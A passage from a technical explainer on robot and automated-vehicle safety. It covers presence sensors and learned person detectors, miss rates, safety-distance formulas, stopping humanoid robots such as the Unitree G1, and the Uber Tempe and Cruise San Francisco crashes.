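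Such a barrier has to stand further back than a kick can reach, because the robot may also fall. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) classifies 126 events involving people and humanoids, including 18 falls onto a person and 10 contacts with a swinging leg. A humanoid 1.4 metres tall that topples forwards can hit someone well over a metre away, and further still if it has drifted during the routine. If a venue doesn't have room for that distance, the organisers can move the show, or choose a routine without kicks and use a barrier strong enough to hold the robot if it falls.

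## Detecting people and knowing what the sensors miss

Many robots share floors, pavements or workbenches with people, so they can't work behind a barrier. They need sensors that trigger a stop. A designer can use these sensors to detect that something is present in a certain space, or to recognise that it is a person, which is harder.

### Why safety engineers prefer to detect presence

A light curtain can't distinguish an arm from a broom handle, so it stops the robot for both. This makes the curtain much easier to specify, because the designer only has to state the smallest object it must detect, not describe what people look like in every posture and kind of clothing. A tester can check the curtain with a rod of that diameter.

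A light curtain lets the robot run only while light reaches its receivers. A dead emitter, a cut cable or a dirty lens has the same effect as an arm blocking the light, so most faults stop the robot. With a camera and person-detecting software, the robot usually runs unless the software detects somebody. If the lens is too dirty for the software to detect anyone, the robot keeps running unless something else checks the image.

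A light curtain across the entrance to a packing cell would also stop the robot for every pallet. Factories often solve this with muting, which suspends the curtain while a pallet passes. Extra sensors trigger the muting, and installers place them so that a pallet blocks them in a pattern that a walking person normally can't. This is a crude way of recognising pallets by their size, and somebody who walks in close beside one may get through without stopping the robot.

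A robot can set off a presence sensor itself. In the factory cell described in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, the Unitree G1 has to stop if either a person or the robot breaks the light curtain. This rule is reasonable for a robot that moves small cubes inside a fixed area, but it would not suit one that had to pass through the light curtain every minute.

For some machines, detecting that something is present isn't enough. A car that braked for every object in the next lane could hardly drive through a town, and a care robot has to touch the person it is helping. These machines need some way to tell objects apart, or at least to predict where each one is going.

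### How the sensors work and what defeats them

A light curtain sends beams from a post of emitters to a matching post of receivers, while a safety laser scanner has its emitter and receiver in one housing. The scanner sweeps a laser beam across a flat, fan-shaped area and times the reflections to measure the distance to each object. Lidar, which many mobile robots and automated cars use to find their way, works on the same principle, often with many beams at different angles.

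A pressure mat closes or opens a circuit when someone steps on it. Radar sends out radio waves and measures their echoes, including the small shift in frequency that a moving body causes. A depth camera measures the distance to each point in its image, either by comparing two views from slightly different positions or by timing pulses of light. A learned person detector is software, usually a neural network, trained on thousands of labelled pictures to mark the parts of a new picture that resemble the people in them.

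The figures below are typical of industrial products, and individual models differ.

| Sensor | What it detects | Response time | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light curtain | Anything thicker than about 14 mm (a finger) or 30 mm (a hand) between the posts | 10 to 20 milliseconds | Reaching round or over it, standing behind it, a shiny surface that bounces light past the person |
| Safety laser scanner | Anything about 70 mm wide (a leg) in one flat plane, up to 3 to 9 metres away | About 100 milliseconds | Leaning over the plane, crawling under it, standing behind a pillar |
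| Pressure mat | The weight of a person, often only above 35 kg | Up to 200 milliseconds | Stepping or leaning over it, a small child, damage from trolleys |
| Radar | A moving body within a few metres, even through dust | About 100 milliseconds | Metal that blocks or reflects the waves, a person who keeps very still |
| Depth camera | Surfaces a few centimetres across within a few metres | About 100 milliseconds | Black, glossy or transparent surfaces, strong sunlight, anything in front of the person |
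| Learned person detector | Whatever resembles the people in its training pictures | Depends on the computer | Crouching, partial hiding, poor light, unusual clothing or loads |

The mounting height of a laser scanner can matter more than its range. Mobile robots usually carry theirs about 20 cm above the floor, where it detects legs. If the scanning plane is much higher than 30 cm, an adult can crawl beneath it, and the limit is lower where there are children. At a robot show, a scanner at ankle height would detect a child who ran across the rope but miss one who leaned in with both feet outside. The boy in Urumqi had leaned in when the robot kicked him. A vertical light curtain along the edge of the stage would detect both children.

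Dark clothing is a smaller problem for safety scanners than people often assume, because manufacturers have to show that the scanners detect material that reflects only about 2% of the light. Cheaper sensors may have no such guarantee. Dust tends to make light curtains and safety scanners stop the robot unnecessarily, whereas it may just make a camera lose sight of the person.

No sensor in the table detects a person behind a solid object. A second sensor on the other side can help, but moving the object is often cheaper.

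### Safety-rated sensors and sensors for finding the way

A navigation laser scanner may measure distance as well as a safety-rated one and still be unfit to protect people. The manufacturer of a safety-rated scanner has shown how small and how dark an object it can detect, how quickly it responds, and what happens when part of it breaks. The scanner tests itself continually and switches the robot off if it finds a fault that could hide a person, whereas a navigation scanner with such a fault may continue to show the room as empty.

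IEC 61496 is the international standard for safety sensors that work without contact. It has separate parts for light curtains, laser scanners and camera-based devices, each with its own tests. This works well for established products but leaves designers without a test for new kinds of sensor.

According to *Safety of machinery* (2019), from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), the IEC TS 62998-1 specification applies only where product-specific standards are missing or incomplete. It covers detecting a body or body part that enters a dangerous area and telling it apart from other objects. It also covers outdoor conditions, and an annex describes children's body sizes and behaviour, which a designer needs if the sensor will protect the public.

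Part 3 of the same series, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), covers individual technologies. It gives different reflectance values for sensors that have to detect bare skin, a clothed limb or a whole body. It also distinguishes between algorithms that engineers write based on requirements and algorithms that a computer derives from training data. Both documents are technical specifications, which carry less weight than a full standard, and Part 3 only gives guidance.

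Besides the light curtain, the engineers who built the G1 cell added a stop that uses the robot's lidar to detect nearby obstacles. They left this stop out of the safety assessment because they had not established its performance level, how many of its own faults it detects, or whether it is independent of the rest of the robot. The stop may still prevent a collision, but they did not use it to justify reducing any other protection.

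Buyers can easily miss this distinction. A brochure that advertises "3D lidar and depth camera" is describing how the robot navigates, and buyers cannot tell from that whether it will stop for a toddler.

### One miss in a hundred hours

Suppose a detector misses one approach in 1,000, and people approach the robot ten times an hour. On average, it misses somebody once every 100 hours. PL d, the second-highest performance level, requires a safety function to fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. The same detector can meet that requirement because these misses don't count as failures.

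A performance level measures only how rarely a safety function malfunctions. The miss rate measures performance insufficiencies, cases where everything works but the detector still doesn't register the person. A manufacturer could improve the performance level by running the same detector on two reliable computers that check each other, but the detector would miss just as many people.

The units also differ, because breakdowns accumulate with hours of operation and misses with the number of times someone approaches the robot. If the robot moved from a quiet store-room to a corridor with 100 approaches an hour, its detector would miss somebody every ten hours, but its performance level would stay the same.

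Engineers need both figures because a poor result on either can leave people unprotected. Even a detector that never misses anyone while it works gives no protection after it breaks down. If it fails unnoticed at the start of an eight-hour shift, the robot won't respond to any of the 80 people who approach it during that shift.

At ten approaches an hour, limiting misses to one in a million hours means the detector can miss only one approach in ten million. Testing can't easily demonstrate such a rate, because engineers would need about 30 million approaches in a row without a miss to be 95% confident of it. At ten an hour, that would take more than 340 years. Demonstrating a rate of one miss in 1,000 with the same confidence would take about 3,000 approaches without a miss.

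Two detectors are better than one if they fail for different reasons. If each misses one approach in 1,000 and the misses are unrelated, both miss the same person once in a million approaches, or once every 100,000 hours at ten approaches an hour. But two cameras side by side will both miss someone behind a pillar. Misses in successive pictures from one camera are also related, since a detector that misses a crouching man in one picture will probably miss him in the next if he is still crouching.

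A missed detection doesn't always lead to an injury, because the robot might be standing still or moving away, or the person might step back. The comparison with PL d is therefore only rough, but at one miss every 100 hours, a robot that can seriously hurt someone clearly needs other protection.

### The pedestrian in Tempe

The best-documented case of a machine that detected a person without recognising her as a person is a car accident. On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. Investigators from the NTSB, the US agency that examines transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct what it had detected.

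The car, a modified Volvo with lidar, radar and cameras, was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h). Its driving system reported no sensor failures during the trip, and the investigators found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car's performance.

| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction, but not in the car's path |
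| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately along the next lane and nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) distinguishes three kinds of perception error. A system can miss an object, assign it to the wrong class, or get its state wrong, for example its speed. The Uber car detected the woman and tracked her until the moment of impact, but it never classified her as a pedestrian and got her movement wrong as a result.

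The software predicted an object's path from its class and its earlier positions. It discarded those positions each time the class changed, so it repeatedly treated a woman who had been crossing the road steadily for several seconds as a new object with no history. It treated unknown objects as stationary and counted them as obstacles only if they were directly in the car's path. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane.

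According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system failed to classify her correctly because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, and its design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". However, the software could predict that a pedestrian would cross mid-block. It did not predict this by default, but only from her observed movement and only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

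The car's designers could reasonably have predicted that some people would cross there on foot, despite signs on the central reservation telling them not to. On a Tuesday that June, the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists on a stretch of about 150 metres around the site, although a concert nearby probably raised the number. The central reservation also had a brick pattern that looked like a path.

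The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid the woman without exceeding its braking limits. It then delayed its response for one second, as programmed. Uber called this "action suppression" and had introduced it because false alarms might make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. She had been looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show. After the delay, the software planned only a gradual slowdown, because it was not designed to brake hard merely to soften a collision. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

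The car could have stopped in time. Its software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared but had to build up to that rate gradually, so stopping from 45 mph would take about 42 metres. The car was more than 100 metres away when the radar first detected her, and roughly 50 metres away when the software first classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact.

The accident involved both of the causes that don't require a fault. The unstable classification was a performance insufficiency. The software was designed to discard her earlier positions, treat unknown objects as stationary and wait for a second, and it did all of this correctly, so these were specification failures. Better recognition would probably have saved her, and so would a rule that used her positions over time, regardless of how the software classified her.

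Uber later made that change and removed the one-second pause. It then fed the sensor data from the crash into the new software and told investigators that the car would have classified her correctly at about 88 metres and started to brake more than four seconds before impact. The company ran this simulation itself, on a case it already knew about, so the result shows that the changes fix this accident but is weak evidence that they would prevent others.

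The NTSB also criticised Uber for monitoring its operators poorly and for reducing the crew from two people to one. These criticisms are fair, but the operator's distraction does not make the software's assumptions any safer. The operator's attention was supposed to be Uber's main protection against those assumptions.

### Can a trained network be a safety sensor?

Learned person detectors are attractive because, unlike a light curtain, they can let a pallet through and still stop the robot for the worker behind it. *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System* (Lee, Jheng and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that used a camera above a robot arm at a grinding station. A small neural network, YOLOv4-tiny, detected people in the image, and a second program checked whether anyone was inside a danger zone drawn on it. The paper reports that the system recognised people 97% of the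 time and could stop the arm within about 50 milliseconds.

The speed is impressive, since many safety scanners take longer just to respond. The 97% is much harder to interpret. If it meant that the system missed 3% of approaches, then at ten approaches an hour it would miss one every three hours and twenty minutes on average. If it applied to single pictures, the system would probably catch many of the missed people a moment later. The training and test pictures also came from the same workstation, split 80% to 20%, so they were probably very similar. A new workstation, or a worker in a different uniform, would be a harder test. A current network would probably score higher than this one from 2020, but the same questions would apply to its score.

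An average miss rate can also hide large differences between groups. Suppose one approach in 50 is by a child, and a detector misses one adult in 2,000 but one child in 40. Its overall miss rate is about one in 1,000, but about half of the people it misses are children, who make up only 2% of those who approach. The same could happen to wheelchair users, people with dark skin in poor light or anyone else who appears rarely or unclearly in the training images. Buyers should therefore ask for a separate miss rate for each group, based on enough people to be meaningful, because even 3,000 test approaches by adults don't show how often the detector misses children.

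Traditional safety standards rely on engineers being able to specify everything a system should do and then verify that it does so. But according to the research that Hoss and his co-authors review, nobody can fully specify perception except by defining a set of training data, so testing is always incomplete. Engineers can specify what a light curtain must detect by giving the diameter of a rod, but nobody can write an equivalent specification for detecting a person.

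The main international document on AI in safety functions is ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India has adopted unchanged as Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I technology can meet existing safety standards as they are.
- Class II technology can't fully meet them, but engineers can make up the difference with additional methods, such as further testing.
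- Class III technology has no known set of methods that would reduce the risk enough.

The document also grades uses of AI by their influence on safety functions, from making decisions inside one down to having no influence. At every level except the lowest, it allows only networks that finish learning during development. A network that kept learning in use would gradually become different from the version engineers tested.

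One of its examples is a warehouse robot whose protective stop depends on a neural network. The network estimates from camera images how far away everything is. Ordinary software turns these estimates into a three-dimensional view and stops the motor if anything is too close. The document puts this network in Class II.

In this example, the network estimates distances and the robot stops for anything too near, so the network doesn't have to recognise people. This keeps much of the advantage of presence detection, because a crouching child and a cardboard box both take up space. The network can still get a distance wrong, perhaps at a glass door or in a building unlike those in its training pictures. But testers can check its estimates against measured distances, which is far easier than checking whether a network can reliably recognise people.

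The example lists what engineers should work out, including how many pictures are enough, what counts as a correct output and when to stop testing. It doesn't set an error rate for the network to meet. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it informs designers but imposes no requirements on them.

Its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, is supposed to go further. *Artificial intelligence*, a summary of Part 1 by the German standards body DIN, describes requirements for using AI inside a safety function, using conventional safety functions to supervise an AI system, and using AI to develop safety functions. Engineers will apply these requirements together with the existing safety standards. The series is still in preparation. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April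 2026.

Until those requirements exist, designers can use a learned detector to supplement a safety-rated sensor. For instance, the detector could slow the robot when it recognises somebody at a distance, while a laser scanner stops the robot for anything that comes close. If the detector misses the person, the scanner still protects them. But if designers let the detector overrule the scanner, a missed detection can cancel the stop.

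### False alarms and disabled sensors

Designers can nearly always make a detector miss fewer people by letting it react to weaker evidence, but it will then react more often when nobody is there. Suppose a detector checks ten pictures a second and raises a false alarm in one picture out of 10,000. If every false alarm stops the robot, that makes 3.6 false stops an hour, or about 29 in an eight-hour shift. If each takes two minutes to reset, the factory loses almost an hour of production per shift.

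Workers under that pressure have good reason to cover the sensor, shrink its field or bridge its output. They may do so just before a rush job, when people are most likely to hurry past the robot. A sensor that misses people slightly more often but stays on can protect them better than a more sensitive one that workers have taped over.

Safeguarding devices may legitimately be off while a programmer teaches a robot from within its reach, according to OSHA's *Industrial Robots and Robot System Safety*. Somebody then has to make sure they are on again before the robot leaves its slow manual mode.

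A common way to reduce false alarms is to wait for confirmation. Requiring the detector to find a person in three successive pictures would remove most random errors but add a delay of two-tenths of a second. However, a person detected only intermittently might never be confirmed. The Uber software had a similar weakness because its classification kept changing. Its one-second pause was also a way of waiting for confirmation, and the car travelled about 19 metres in that time.

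Uber had reason to worry about sudden braking. Between September 2016 and the accident, its test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of those another vehicle hit them from behind. The NTSB does not report whether unexpected braking played a part. After Uber removed the pause, it told investigators that false alarms had not increased, although by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

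Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because Uber's radar and the car's used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between two commands. After the accident, Uber moved its radar to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which commands would take priority, so that both systems could run at once.

Designers can also make false alarms less disruptive. If a robot slows down when its detector is unsure and stops only when something is close, a shadow delays it by a few seconds instead of two minutes. Workers are then less likely to disable the detector, so designers can make it more sensitive.

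The same approach might have worked in Tempe. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres from where it hit the woman, and its software had not determined what she was. If the car had begun braking gently then, at 2 metres per second squared, it would have reached that point about a second later and at 23 mph instead of 39. She might have been out of its path by then, and if not, she would have had a much better chance of surviving.

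## Setting the safety distance and stopping in time

After a sensor detects someone, the robot needs time to receive the signal and slow down, and the person keeps walking in the meantime. Designers therefore work out how far a person can walk before the robot is no longer dangerous, and place the sensor at least that far from the robot.

### How far a person gets before the machine stops

The international standard for this calculation is ISO 13855. Until 2024 its basic formula for the separation distance S was:

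S = K·T + C

K is the standard's assumed approach speed, which is 1,600 millimetres per second for walking and 2,000 for a reaching hand or arm. T is the overall response time, from when the sensor reacts until the danger has ended. A person moving at speed K covers a distance of K·T in that time.

C allows for the part of the body that has already passed the sensor when the sensor reacts. For a light curtain that detects objects at least d millimetres thick, C is 8(d − 14) millimetres. A curtain that detects a 14 mm finger needs no allowance. If d is 30, fingers can slip between two beams before the hand breaks one, so C is 128 mm.

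Suppose an arm behind a light curtain with 30 mm resolution takes 0.3 seconds to stop, including all delays. At the speed of a reaching hand, the safety distance S is 2,000 × 0.3 + 128, or 728 mm. According to *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide by the safety equipment maker Pilz, designers may use walking speed instead if the first result exceeds 500 mm, as long as the new distance is at least 500 mm. This reduces the distance to 608 mm.

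The 2024 edition replaces C with a term called the reaching distance, D_DS, and adds a supplement, Z, for things like measurement errors and brakes that lose torque:

S = K·T + D_DS + Z

Designers who measure the stopping time T use the longest of ten stops, not the average. If an arm stops in 0.3 seconds nine times and takes 0.5 seconds once, T is 0.5 seconds, and the light curtain has to be 32 cm farther away than if T were 0.3 seconds.

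The formula has limits that matter outside factories. ISO 13855 leaves out running, jumping and falling, and it covers only safeguards for people aged 14 and over. A child at a robot show might run at 3 metres per second, nearly twice the assumed walking speed. A sensor placed according to the formula would then be little more than half as far from the robot as it should be.

### When the robot is moving too

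A robot that moves towards a person also helps to close the gap. For speed and separation monitoring, in which a robot slows or stops as people come near, the specification ISO/TS 15066 has a longer formula. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring*, set it out as follows:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The first three terms are the distances that the person and the robot cover after detection. During the reaction time, T_r, the robot has not begun to brake, so it continues at its speed v_r and covers S_r = v_r·T_r. During the stopping time, T_s, it brakes over the stopping distance S_s. The person walks towards it throughout, covering S_h = v_h(T_r + T_s), where v_h is 1.6 metres per second unless the system measures the person's real speed. C has the same meaning as before, and Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in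 locating the person and the robot.

The person's own movement often contributes the most to the safety distance. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) describes an arm that reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.43, during which a person walks 0.85 metres. For a much faster arm, *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives a total of only 0.236 metres, before adding C and the error in the person's position. That figure looks too low, because it combines a robot speed of 5 metres per second with a stopping time of 100 milliseconds and a stopping distance of 50 mm. An arm that braked evenly from that speed in that time would travel 250 mm, which would bring the total to about 0.44 metres.

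Reaction times are easy to underestimate, particularly with cameras. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, measured the delay of a system that uses neural networks to locate people. They flashed a light bulb in front of the camera and timed how long the robot took to slow down. The delay was longest when the bulb lit up just after the camera had taken a picture, because the system had to go through most of its processing twice. A person can step forward at that moment too, so the longest delay has to go into the formula, where every extra tenth of a second adds 16 cm to the safety distance.

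Since floor space costs money, engineers look for ways to shorten the distance. The specification lets a robot recalculate it continuously from actual speeds, so people can come closer when the robot is moving slowly. Himmelsbach and his co-authors would also like to use a shorter distance for driverless vehicles than for people, using a thermal camera to tell them apart. But clothes and helmets hide much of a person's heat, and a person misclassified as a vehicle would be given the shorter distance.

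### A humanoid in a three-metre cell

Caiwu Ding and three other Siemens engineers worked through the calculation for a Unitree G1 in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. The factory cell where the robot carries its cubes measures about 3 by 1.5 metres. When something breaks the light curtain, a safety controller outside the robot sends it a wireless command to stop. The delays are:

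| Step | Time in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| The light curtain reacts | 11 |
| The safety controller's input registers the signal | 4 to 10 |
| The controller runs through its programme | 15 to 40 |
| The wireless message reaches the robot | 30 to 39 normally, at most 192 |
| The robot's computer handles the message | 5 to 20 |
| The robot comes to a balanced standstill | 300 to 1,000 |

The limit of 192 milliseconds comes from a watchdog, a timer that stops the robot if no valid message arrives in time.

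The engineers give a worst-case response time of about 1.1 seconds, so at 1.6 metres per second the separation distance is 1.76 metres plus C. But the slowest times in the table add up to 1.1 seconds only if the wireless message takes its normal 39 milliseconds. If the message is lost, the robot may not begin to stop until the watchdog timer runs out. The total is then about 1.27 seconds, and the distance is about 2.0 metres plus C.

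Both distances are longer than the cell's shorter side. If the curtain ran along a long side, the robot would be too close to it anywhere in the cell. If the curtain ran along a short side, the whole robot would have to stay within roughly the farthest metre of the cell. The designers could set the curtain further out, but then they would need up to two metres of empty floor in front of a cell that may be only 1.5 metres deep.

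The robot can also walk towards the curtain. At an illustrative speed of half a metre per second, it would travel about another 0.4 metres before stopping, assuming it slowed down evenly. Ding and colleagues limit this by restricting where the robot may walk and how fast.

Nearly all of the safety distance is needed because a walking robot takes so long to stop. If the robot always stopped in 0.3 seconds instead of one, the distance could be 1.1 metres shorter. A light curtain that reacted instantly would shorten it by less than 2 cm.

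The team also tested what happens when the robot loses contact with its safety controller. They switched off the wireless access point, disconnected its antenna, unplugged the network cable and stopped the controller, three times each. In all 12 trials the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds.

This is encouraging, because a lost connection is one of the likelier faults in such a cell. But a robot that falls in one stop out of ten could also succeed in all 12 trials. The longest stop took 1.3 seconds, slightly more than the sum of all the worst times in the table, even though nobody had to break the light curtain first in these trials. So the one-second limit for the robot's own stop may be a little optimistic. The engineers have not yet published a full set of stopping distances at different speeds.

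### Why cutting the power makes an arm safe and a walking robot fall

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three ways to stop:

| Stop category | What happens to the power |
|---|---|
| 0 | The control system cuts it at once |
| 1 | The motors use it to brake, and the control system cuts it once the machine is still |
| 2 | The motors use it to brake, and it stays on |

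A category 0 stop suits most industrial arms. When the power goes, springs press the brakes onto the joints and hold the arm in place. The arm then needs no electricity, software or working sensors to stay still, so standstill without power is the usual safe state.

A walking robot stays upright only by constantly adjusting its joints, so it falls if someone cuts the power in mid-step. A falling G1 brings more than 30 kg down on anyone beside it, quite possibly the person the stop was meant to protect. The robot's safe state is to stand balanced with the motors on. Safety standards for machinery, however, are written on the assumption that a machine becomes harmless when it loses power. Ding and his colleagues call the resulting problem the "fail-passive gap".

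The G1's stop has been tentatively compared to category 1, but it seems closer to category 2 because the robot needs power for as long as it stands. The difference matters because the standards accept only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop.

A humanoid's stopping time depends on when in its stride the stop command arrives. It can slow down quickly with both feet on the ground, but if one foot is in the air, it usually has to put that foot down in the right place before it can stand still, and braking too hard may tip it over. Designers therefore have to use the longest stopping time.

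The engineers could use established methods to assess everything from the light curtain to the outgoing stop command, but not the robot's response. For comparison, they cite a Siemens emergency stop for ordinary machines, which ends in two contactors, heavy-duty switches that cut the power to the motors. The pair's dangerous failure rate, based on known failure data, is about 1.5 per billion hours. In the humanoid cell, a wireless receiver and the robot's balancing software replace the contactors, and nobody has a failure rate for either. The G1's onboard computer isn't safety-rated, and no published standard covers how to assess a stop that depends on balance, though ISO is drafting one for robots that have to balance.

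A standing humanoid still depends on its balancing software after it has stopped. A contactor that has opened stays open, but the robot can fall a minute later if the software crashes or a sensor drops out, which could injure anyone who has approached to clear a problem. If people have to work within its reach, it would be safer to hang the robot from a frame or sit it down first, and then cut the power.

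### Predicting whether a humanoid can still stop

Three of the four Siemens engineers also worked on a way to tell, from moment to moment, whether a stop would succeed. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, studied a G1 that carries an object from a conveyor cart to another place and puts it down. When someone triggers a stop, a separate programme called the fallback controller takes over and brings the robot to a fixed upright stance with its arms in a default position.

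The researchers define a robot's state, meaning the position and motion of its body, as stoppable if the fallback controller is likely enough to succeed from there:

V(x) = the probability that the robot, starting from state x, reaches the final stance within a time limit without falling, colliding or overstraining a joint

A state is stoppable if V(x) is at least a threshold the designers choose. Nobody can calculate V exactly for a robot with 29 joints, so the team estimated it from simulated stops. They recorded the real robot doing its task, loaded the recorded states into a simulator, triggered a stop from each and noted how it ended. They then trained a neural network to predict the outcome from the state alone.

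Most states add little to the network's training, because the stop obviously succeeds in them. The team therefore took more samples from the parts of the task where earlier versions of the network had made mistakes. In simulation, a network trained this way on about 7,300 samples recognised 88% of the states in which the stop would fail. A network trained on evenly spaced samples needed about 12,600 to recognise 89%.

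The simulated stops failed surprisingly often. When the researchers sampled states evenly from the real robot's runs, about 35% were unstoppable, mainly while the robot was picking up or putting down the object. Typically the robot stayed standing with its legs still, but its upper body hit something, because the fallback controller moves the arms to their default position without taking the surroundings into account. If a person's head were in the way instead of the conveyor, the stop itself could injure them.

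On five new runs of the real robot, the network recognised 94.1% of the unstoppable states and 70.0% of the stoppable ones. In a sample of 1,000 states, 350 of them unstoppable, it would miss about 21 unstoppable states and raise about 195 false alarms. The researchers consider this caution desirable because a missed danger does more harm than an unnecessary stop. That is true of each decision, but a robot that keeps stopping unnecessarily gives its owner a reason to switch the monitor off.

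In simulations with higher floor friction, the share of unstoppable states that the network detected fell from 89% to 75%. A robot that brakes hard on a grippy floor can tip over its own feet, and the network had not learned to predict this.

Sun and colleagues' argument that their monitor can meet safety integrity level 2, a grade roughly equivalent to PL d, is unsound. They rely on the monitor recognising over 99% of unstoppable states at its most cautious setting, but that figure measures the accuracy of predictions in a simulator. For a safety function in constant use, the grade limits dangerous failures per hour and also requires evidence about the hardware and how engineers developed the software. At the same setting, the monitor also wrongly rejects 38% of stoppable states. The later Siemens paper is more careful, saying that a monitor of this kind can reduce the risk but can't by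 itself support certification.

For now, the method is probably more useful as a design tool than as a live safeguard. It shows designers where in a task a stop would go wrong, so they can change the task or the fallback controller. For example, they could make the robot withdraw its hand from the conveyor before it lowers its arm. The researchers have not yet connected the monitor to the software that would trigger a stop.

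### What makes a script interruptible

After the accident at the Linyi shopping centre in March 2026, the rental company said its robot could not stop the routine in time. Yicai reported that children had climbed over the safety line and were touching the robots. If they had been there for more than a moment before the robot's leg hit the boy, someone may have had time to stop the show.

The company's statement could mean that the software ignored stop commands until the routine ended. It could also mean that the robot accepted them but couldn't halt mid-kick. A programmer can fix the first problem, but the second requires a different routine or a larger safety distance.

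Whether a stop command works in time depends on where it enters the system. In the simplest arrangement, the software that starts the stored routines checks for a stop command only between routines. If an operator presses the button five seconds into a 90-second routine, the robot will continue for another 85 seconds.

It is much better to send the stop command to the motion controller, the software that reads the next set of joint positions from the script, usually hundreds of times a second. The controller can then abandon the script almost at once and guide the robot into a stable stance. Cutting power to the motors works even when the software has crashed, but the robot falls. A show robot should probably have both kinds of stop, with the power cut as a last resort for when the controlled stop fails and nobody is close enough for the robot to fall on.

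Software cannot stop some movements partway through. A robot that has jumped has nothing to push against until it lands. In a spinning kick, the robot is turning on one foot and has to put the other down before it can stand still. The designer needs to find the longest period in the script during which the robot cannot stop and add it to the response time.

Suppose a sensor and its wireless link take 0.2 seconds, the rest of the kick takes one second, and the robot needs another half second to steady itself. The response time is then 1.7 seconds, in which an adult walks 2.7 metres and a child running at 3 metres per second covers 5.1 metres. If the script runs three such kicks without a pause, the response time rises to 3.7 seconds and the child covers 11 metres. These distances are measured from the furthest point the foot can reach. An operator who must notice the child and press a button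 will need more time than a sensor.

Few shopping centres have that much room. The script's author can shorten the distance by adding hold points, where the robot pauses with both feet on the ground, as it does before the kick in the park example. With a hold point before each kick, the robot has to finish at most one kick after a stop command. The pauses will make the routine look less fluid, so a show company might leave them out.

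After a stop, the robot must stay stopped until somebody deliberately resets it. In the Siemens cell, the safety controller holds the stop command even after the light curtain is clear again. An operator has to check the cell and acknowledge the stop on a control panel. The driverless forklift in Washington State did not need a reset when it had only detected an obstacle, and it killed a man who had just removed one.

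Someone who has walked all the way through a light curtain no longer breaks any beam, so the controller receives the same signal as when the cell is empty. Where a whole person can fit inside, ISO 13855 requires measures against an unexpected restart. The reset button also has to be out of reach from inside the cell. Otherwise the person inside could press it, or a colleague could lean in and press it without looking around.

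When a robot follows a script, the operator also needs to know where it will resume. If it carries on from the point of interruption, it may go straight into the kick that the stop prevented. It would be safer to send it back to the beginning of the script, slowly and with everyone at a distance. If the robot was carrying something when it stopped, it may have dropped the object or be holding it badly.

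### When the safe response causes the injury

A robot that stops correctly can still injure someone if it is programmed to move again afterwards. This happened in San Francisco on the night of 2 October 2023, when a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her along the road. Cruise (2024) published a partly redacted technical investigation by Exponent, an engineering consultancy it had hired.

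The woman was crossing against the signal when a human-driven Nissan in the next lane hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's first contact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph (35 km/h) |
| −0.78 | She landed in the Cruise car's lane, 6.55 metres before the point of contact |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car sent the command to brake, at 19.1 mph |
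| 0 | It hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel ran over her |
| 1.78 | It came to a stop |
| 1.83 | It began to pull over with her underneath |
| 3.8 | A wheel slipped because her body was resisting the movement |
| 5.8 | The software registered that one wheel was turning differently from the others, and began to stop the car |
| 8.8 | The car stopped for good, about 6 metres further on, after reaching 7.7 mph (12 km/h) |

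Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided her entirely if it had started braking as soon as she landed in its lane. It started about half a second later, after covering about 4.4 of the 6.55 metres. Exponent also concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, but that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking what had happened.

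After a collision, the car's software could either make an emergency stop and stay where it was or pull over to the outermost lane. Its estimate of the woman's position was inaccurate, so it wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and pulled over. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, and the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. One of the car's cameras had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and did not identify what they were.

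Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the car was designed to minimise safety risks and other disruption after a collision, in many cases by pulling over out of traffic. That makes sense after a minor scrape on a busy road, where another driver might hit a stationary car.

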